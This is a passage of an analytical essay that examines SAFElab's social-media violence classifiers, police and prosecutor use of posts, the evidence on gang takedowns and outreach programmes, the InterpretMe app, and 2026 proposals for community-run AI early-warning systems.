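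Prosecutors in New Orleans are more open about using AI. Daniel Shanks, who works for the district attorney there, said in November 2025 that a search warrant to a social media company can return terabytes of data, and that prosecutors have begun to rely on large language models to find the relevant parts. This is a new way for a misreading to enter a case, because a lawyer may never see the harmless posts around the one the model picks out. The NYPD's policy gives no error rates for its tools, so the public can't tell whether they handle AAVE any better than the Chicago classifiers did.

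### What Patton proposed

In August 2020, after looting in the city, Chicago set up a 20-person police unit to watch social media around the clock. Patton warned in NPR's *Police Monitoring Of Social Media Sparks Concerns In Black And Brown Communities* of "gross misinterpretation that can lead to mass incarceration". He said police, lawyers and judges use posts as negative character testimony without checking whether they have understood them. But he said social media can give important insights and that people do get hurt over what they say online. He wanted a broad task force to work out when police should use social media.

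The following year he published specific demands with two social work students at SAFElab. Patton, Darkwa and Anguiano (2021), in *Recommendations to End Virtual Stop and Frisk Policing on Social Media*, describe their "largest ask" as an end to surveillance of Black and brown communities that police alone analyse. A group of local people, perhaps based at a research lab or a charity, would interpret posts first. This falls short of a ban on monitoring, although the same passage also calls for an end to "proactive surveillance", which the authors say does little to stop crime. The NYPD's current rules meet few of their demands:

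| Proposal in 2021 | NYPD rules in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Local people interpret posts before police rely on them | Only NYPD staff review a proposed entry in the gang database |
| Police tell people that they are on the database | Police must tell a parent or guardian of anyone under 18 within 60 days, unless this would interfere with an investigation; they have no duty to tell adults |
| Information from social media has an expiry date | Police review entries every two years for under-18s and every three for adults, and must remove them unless the person has a relevant arrest, is in custody or is on parole or probation |
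| Police stop using undercover accounts | No ban |
| People punished because of social media monitoring can seek exoneration | No provision |

Community review would probably have helped Jelani Henry, if the reviewers could tell members of the Goodfellas from people who only knew them. But it might not reduce the number of posts that look threatening, since SAFElab's local experts saw far more aggression than its students did. Reviewers would also be interpreting their neighbours' posts for the police, so they could lose the trust that makes them useful.

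Patton and colleagues also want to end conspiracy charges based on information from social media surveillance. This is their most far-reaching legal proposal, because it would apply even when police read the posts correctly. It might have ruled out the charge against the man looking for ammunition. The exoneration proposal also raises a difficulty, since many convictions rest on posts together with other evidence, and Patton and colleagues don't say how a court should separate the two.

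### The police case for monitoring

In November 2025, Patton gave a keynote address at a University of Maryland symposium, where he also heard police and prosecutors give their side. *Addressing the Role of Social Media in Catalyzing Community Gun Violence*, which he wrote with Abt, Magori and colleagues, recounts the event. Kevin O'Connor, a retired NYPD assistant commissioner, described videos that taunted rivals and set off retaliatory shootings. His division used fake profiles, often of women, to follow high-risk people and map hundreds of gangs and feuds. He said he also used this information to warn families, and argued that police should share some of it with outreach workers and let them deal with the conflict.

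Amanda Eagan, who runs a Baltimore police unit that monitors public posts, gave the example of a large neighbourhood party in 2023. Police missed signs of it, sent too few officers, and a mass shooting followed. Spotting a party takes much less interpretation than deciding whether a lyric is a threat, so Patton's argument about misreading barely applies here. Eagan said her unit doesn't use fake accounts or generative AI and strictly limits how long it keeps data. If so, police can monitor social media without some of the practices Patton objects to.

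Shanks, the New Orleans prosecutor, said posts can help establish motive, intent and who knew whom. But he shared part of Patton's concern, warning that prosecutors can mistake rap videos for confessions and that a network of suspects can keep growing until it includes people who pose little risk.

### Do gang operations reduce shootings?

The speakers at the symposium chose their own examples, and nobody counted how many shootings monitoring had prevented. The best available evidence comes from New York's "gang takedowns", in which police arrest many suspected gang members at once and prosecutors charge them with conspiracy. Chalfin, LaForest and Kaplan (2021) found in *Can Precision Policing Reduce Gun Violence?* that gun violence in and around public housing fell by about a third in the year after a takedown. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, Chalfin argued that takedowns also involve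 far fewer people than stop and frisk.

New York's gang takedowns relied heavily on social media, and fewer people seem to have been shot afterwards. This is a serious problem for Patton's claim, made with his co-authors in 2017, that the city's extra gang policing had done nothing to reduce crime. In 2021 he made the same claim about online surveillance.

The study can't show how much of this was due to social media monitoring, because a takedown combines it with other detective work, mass arrests and the threat of long sentences. It also can't show that police arrested the right people. Suppose that six of the 40 people arrested in a raid had done all the shooting. Shootings would fall after the raid even if the other 34 were harmless, and the results would look the same as if all 40 had been dangerous. A takedown can therefore save lives and still punish people for posts that police misread.

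More recent figures have the same limitation. In The Marshall Project's *Why New York's 'Precision Policing' Raises Civil Rights Concerns* (2026), the NYPD's commissioner credits "precision policing", which includes the gang database, with a fall in crime in the Bronx. Phillip Atiba Solomon, who heads the Center for Policing Equity, replied that record declines tend to follow record spikes. The evidence from Baltimore is better. In *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale*, Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues estimate that the city's homicide rate was about 25% lower than that of a comparison built from other large cities. They link the fall to a strategy that targets the people most likely to be involved in group violence. Eagan's unit supports this strategy, but the researchers found no single mechanism that explained most of the decline.

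Programmes that don't depend on arrests can reduce shootings too. *Do Cure Violence Programs Reduce Gun Violence?* (Avram, Koepcke and colleagues, 2024) studied New York programmes that send trusted local people to settle disputes, and found a 14% reduction in shootings. That is less than half the effect of a takedown, but the two studies covered different places and periods, and the outreach programmes put nobody in jail. Neither study compared outreach workers with police officers acting on the same posts, the comparison that would test Patton's main proposal.

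## What does SAFElab withhold from the police, and what does it offer them?

SAFElab writes in *Ethics*, the guidelines on its website, that it "currently" shares none of its datasets with law enforcement or with anyone who uses punitive methods, and that it will keep reviewing this with its community partners. The word "currently" means the policy could change, and the policy does not mention code, trained classifiers or advice.

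SAFElab's data could be very useful to a police gang unit. By December 2018 the lab had collected over two million tweets from about 9,000 people in Chicago, according to the notes for Patton's *Can AI Reduce Gang Violence or Cause More Harm?* (2018), a talk at the National Academies. Police can read public tweets on their own, but the lab also has labels for several thousand of these tweets, which annotators chose after looking into the writer's friends, arrests and bereavements.

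To limit what outsiders can learn from its publications, SAFElab also alters the text of posts so that nobody can search for them, leaves out usernames and faces, and illustrates its papers with similar pictures from elsewhere. It deletes posts from its dataset when the user goes private or the platform suspends the account, whereas the NYPD uses software to keep copies of posts that users might delete. The lab's advisory board meets monthly and consists of experts, violence prevention workers and community members, including formerly gang-involved young people.

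SAFElab's approach is weakest on consent. University ethics boards treat public posts as exempt, so the lab says it must find other ways to be accountable. It considers individual consent "unreasonable to expect" from the people it studies, and is working on consent from families or communities instead.

### Data, code and deployment

In the introduction to a 2021 New Public interview, *Can Machine Learning Break the Cycle of Violence?*, the interviewer writes that the lab doesn't partner with police "in any way". In practice, the lab's approach has differed for its data, its code and its working software.

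Zhong and colleagues worried that mislabelled tweets could criminalise young Black and Latino people, yet they put their code online, where anyone, including the police, can download it. They withheld the domain experts' highlights and comments for privacy reasons, but offered them to researchers who signed an agreement on their use. They directed anyone who wanted the original tweets to the team behind the 2018 classifier. These arrangements seem to conflict with the lab's statement that nobody outside its research team has access to the data. The guidelines are undated, so the lab may have tightened its rules after 2019. But it can't delete a post from a copy that another researcher already holds.

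The code matters less than the data. Police who downloaded it would still have to collect local tweets, label them and train a classifier.

Patton first planned for the software to send alerts to social workers and outreach workers. In an early interview, VICE's *This algorithm will try to predict which gang threats on Twitter*, he imagined a worker getting a phone message when two people were arguing, then calling one of them in for a talk. But in early 2021 he told Verizon, "We're not deploying, we're creating conversations," and gave ethics as the reason. Violence prevention groups still hadn't received the algorithms by August 2023. In WPSU's *Social media could be fueling gun violence among young people*, an NPR interview, the reporter Alec MacGillis said Patton and his colleagues thought sharing them would look too much like police surveillance.

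Patton doesn't appear to have published a refusal to let police have the tools. He came close in August 2019, after the mass shootings in El Paso and Dayton, when President Trump wanted software to detect mass shooters in advance. Patton said he wasn't comfortable with AI as a prevention tool until people had dealt with its bias, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Trump wants to "detect mass shooters before they strike." It won't work* (2019). That objection applies to every user, not only the police, and would no longer hold if somebody fixed the bias.

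At other times he sounded open to sharing. When VICE asked whether police might use his algorithm against future crimes, he replied that they already analysed social networks to find high-risk people, and that he proposed a closer look at the language. In 2019 he was wary of the software police were using, but University of Chicago Magazine reported that he wanted his own tool to help courts, social workers and the public understand young people. Police don't get the software now because he deploys it to nobody, but it is unclear what would happen if he gave it to someone else.

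### Advice for police

In the 2018 talk, Patton asked whether social media had become a new apparatus for mass incarceration. A few slides later he proposed new tools "to aid law enforcement" as well as schools and government officials. By tools he seems to have meant lessons rather than classifiers, since the plan was a three-year pilot in Chicago to design "learning environments" with educators, residents and people who had recently been in prison.

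The following May, Patton (2019) gave police more specific advice in *Using Twitter to Predict Gang Violence*, a column for Columbia's news site. He argued that officers who look only at the most threatening posts miss the grief and stress that often come first. He also warned that the posts are hard to understand without local knowledge, and said that most of the young people are looking for help. The subheading, which an editor may have written, attributes to Patton the blunter view that law enforcement officials "should analyze" posts about grief.

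The column doesn't explain what an officer should do after finding a grieving teenager, such as whether to call a counsellor or open a file. Without that explanation, the column is an argument for police to read more of what teenagers post, including posts that threaten nobody. Patton's 2021 proposals, under which local people would interpret posts before police relied on them, are much more cautious.

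Patton has also worked on policing from outside police departments, in ways that don't involve handing over data. He gave a congressional briefing on social work and the future of policing in January 2020 and joined Axon's Community Advisory Coalition in 2022, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022).

### InterpretMe

SAFElab offers police officers, teachers and journalists InterpretMe, a web app that guides them through a post before they decide how to respond. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Young People Seem to Make Threats on Social Media*, the app grew out of weekly meetings in Brooklyn, where young people at the Brownsville Community Justice Center explained slang, emoji and local expressions to Columbia social work students. The lab first used their explanations to build an online course with fictional cases. In one kind of case, a student seems depressed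 or violent, and the user looks at older posts or asks the student's friends before deciding what to tell the principal.

In the app, users upload real posts and go through five steps:

1. **Learn.** The user looks at the writer's other activity and interests.
2. **Reflection.** The user imagines being a close relative of the writer, then thinks the post over with a friend or colleague of similar identity and experience to the writer.
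3. **Contextualize.** The user considers the writer's circumstances, culture and language, whether the writer may have mental health problems, and whether the words come from a song or film.
4. **Interpret to act.** The user gives a final interpretation.
5. **Act.** The user decides whether the post may cause no harm, possible harm or probable harm.

The user then receives a report of this interpretation. The steps resemble CASM but omit its final check by a second annotator and someone who knows the community. A Black colleague from another city may have no idea what a Brooklyn teenager means. The first step also has an officer look further into a teenager's account. The last step covers only harm, so an officer who correctly recognises grief has no category for it.

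SAFElab tested the course on 60 teachers, 50 journalists and 30 law enforcement officials, surveying them before and after about how bias might affect their reading of posts. Siva Mathiyazhagan, the lab's associate director of strategies and impact, said bias scores fell in all three groups. The Annenberg School for Communication gives no scores and mentions no control group. People who have just taken a course on bias can often guess which answers the researchers hope for, so some drop was likely even if the course taught them little.

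A lower bias score also doesn't show that officers now read posts correctly. To test that, researchers could collect posts whose writers had explained what they meant, randomly assign officers to take the course or not, and count how many harmless posts each group called threats. The published test covered the scripted course but not the app, in which officers choose the posts themselves.

The lab's funding pitch, MIT Solve's *Interpret Me*, nonetheless says the tool significantly reduces professionals' personal biases. The lab planned to sell it by subscription to police, media companies and school districts. The pitch also mentions Lamanta Reese, a 19-year-old from Chicago's South Side who was shot 11 times on his front porch. Some people believe a rival crew took a smiley face he had posted as an insult to a rival's mother. If they are right, the people who fatally misread the post knew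 the neighbourhood and its feuds, and a course for police and teachers would not have reached them.

Mathiyazhagan said the lab plans to add machine learning to the next version, which could flag song lyrics that a user had missed. Police officers would then be using SAFElab's AI, although only on posts they had already found. That is less dangerous than software that searches everyone's posts for suspects, and it could stop an officer from treating a lyric as a confession. But it would be harder for the lab to say that it keeps its technology away from police.

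### The 2026 recommendations

In his keynote at the University of Maryland in November 2025, Patton called social media a "digital neighborhood" and argued for teams from several fields that look for young people's strengths as well as signs of distress. He wanted strict rules on data and openness about how posts affect decisions. The white paper that followed in February 2026, by Abt and colleagues, including Patton, goes further and recommends AI-assisted early warning systems. Communities would help design these systems, which would look for moments when someone could calm a dispute or offer support. The conditions include transparency, consent, limits on how long data is kept, and separation from law enforcement.

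The consent condition is hard to meet, since SAFElab itself considers it unreasonable to expect individual consent. A system that monitors only volunteers would probably miss many of the people most likely to shoot or be shot. If a community group consents on everyone's behalf, the system could monitor a teenager who never agreed to it.

The white paper also calls for national standards on how outreach workers, researchers, police and prosecutors interpret posts, with training to tell credible threats from performance and grief. In March, Abt, Patton and Richardson (2026) rejected "more surveillance" in *Social Media Fuels Community Violence. Prevention Needs an Upgrade*, but wrote that police can step in when threats are "credible and imminent". They wanted police, outreach workers, technology companies and young people to coordinate better.

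On policing, this extends Patton's position in 2020, when he already accepted that police might sometimes need to use social media. His position on AI has changed more. Five years earlier he was not deploying his tools at all, and now he and his co-authors recommend that communities use AI to look for signs of trouble. The white paper's wording may be a compromise among its eight authors, but Patton also signed the shorter article.

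The two recommendations are in tension. Suppose an outreach group's software finds a credible threat to shoot someone that evening. Somebody may die if the group doesn't call the police, but calling them means the system is no longer fully separate from law enforcement. Neither text specifies who would decide that a threat is credible or how much police would learn. The group could report only that threat and withhold the rest of its data, but officers would then have good reason to ask for more.

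In a workshop at the symposium, several groups wanted to share more than warnings and asked for regularly updated datasets of slang, emoji and imagery to help both police and outreach workers. A glossary without names would expose far less than SAFElab's tweets and might prevent some misreadings, but it would also give police better search terms.

### Help and surveillance from the same alert

A more accurate classifier would not remove the danger. Suppose it correctly identifies a boy who is mourning a friend. A counsellor could use the alert to visit him, but a gang unit that had heard of Patton's two-day window between loss and aggression could use it to follow him and his friends. Fixing the misreadings would reduce wasted effort for both, which could make monitoring more attractive to the police.

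"The tools that we create can be used against them," Patton told New Public, speaking of young Black and brown people. He described his lab's theoretical work as a search for a middle ground. He and his co-authors raised the same concern about CASM in 2020. Even a correct label could criminalise someone if it reached the wrong people, but Zhong and colleagues worried only about incorrect labels.

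Commercial monitoring shows how loosely people can apply a category. Staff at Dataminr, which scans social media and sends alerts to clients, flagged posts by "potential gang members" although the company had no set definition of the term, according to The Intercept (2020). One source recalled that these included school-age children, some in late middle school. The article also includes a denial that any alert topic existed for crime or gang-related events. The sources' account doesn't involve SAFElab's software, but it describes the kind of use Patton fears.

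SAFElab's refusal has little effect on what police can get elsewhere. Prosecutors in New Orleans already search social media data with large language models, and they don't need a classifier from 2018. The refusal still protects the people in the lab's own dataset, and it may help young people trust the researchers.

JoyNet, one of the lab's newer projects, mostly avoids the problem. SAFElab's *Products* describes it as an AI-driven mental health hub. It learns from examples of joyful posts that 18- to 24-year-olds in Philadelphia and New York supplied. Software that detects joyful posts is of little use to police, but it is also less likely to identify someone who needs an urgent visit.

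### Could withholding the software cost lives?

Killings of 15- to 19-year-olds in the United States rose 91% between 2014 and 2021, MacGillis told NPR. Police and violence prevention workers kept telling him that social media was making conflicts worse. He described Patton's algorithms as "pretty successful" at finding posts that signalled aggression or self-harm. If he is right, withholding the algorithms from outreach workers out of ethical caution may have left some teenagers without help that could have saved them, a risk the lab's guidelines don't mention.

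In the published results, most of the tweets that the 2018 classifier flagged as aggressive were false alarms, though it was better at identifying tweets about loss. No study has shown that acting on its alerts prevents shootings, so nobody knows whether SAFElab is withholding a tool that works.

Social Sentinel, a commercial service that two former university police chiefs launched in 2015, offers a discouraging comparison. It told schools and colleges that it scanned more than a billion posts a day. A newspaper investigation on the Pulitzer Center's website examined more than 4,200 posts that the service had flagged to four colleges between November 2015 and March 2019, and found none that seemed to contain a serious, imminent threat of violence or self-harm. Some schools said the alerts had led them to students with mental health problems, but none could name a student whose life the service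 had saved.

This isn't decisive, because prevented deaths are hard to identify, and serious threats are probably rarer among college students than in a Chicago network that had already lost several members. SAFElab also had local people to interpret its data.

Outreach workers already do some of this by hand. Lorenzo Sanders, who works for Peace for DC, told the Maryland symposium that he checks the pages of the two most active high-risk men in his area every day. He knows them and their neighbourhood, so an algorithm might add little for those two, though it could cover many more people than he can. A trial could give alerts to some outreach teams but not others, exclude the police, and compare shootings and the number of young people the teams approached by mistake. Abt and colleagues note that there have been few evaluations of AI-supported interventions of any kind.
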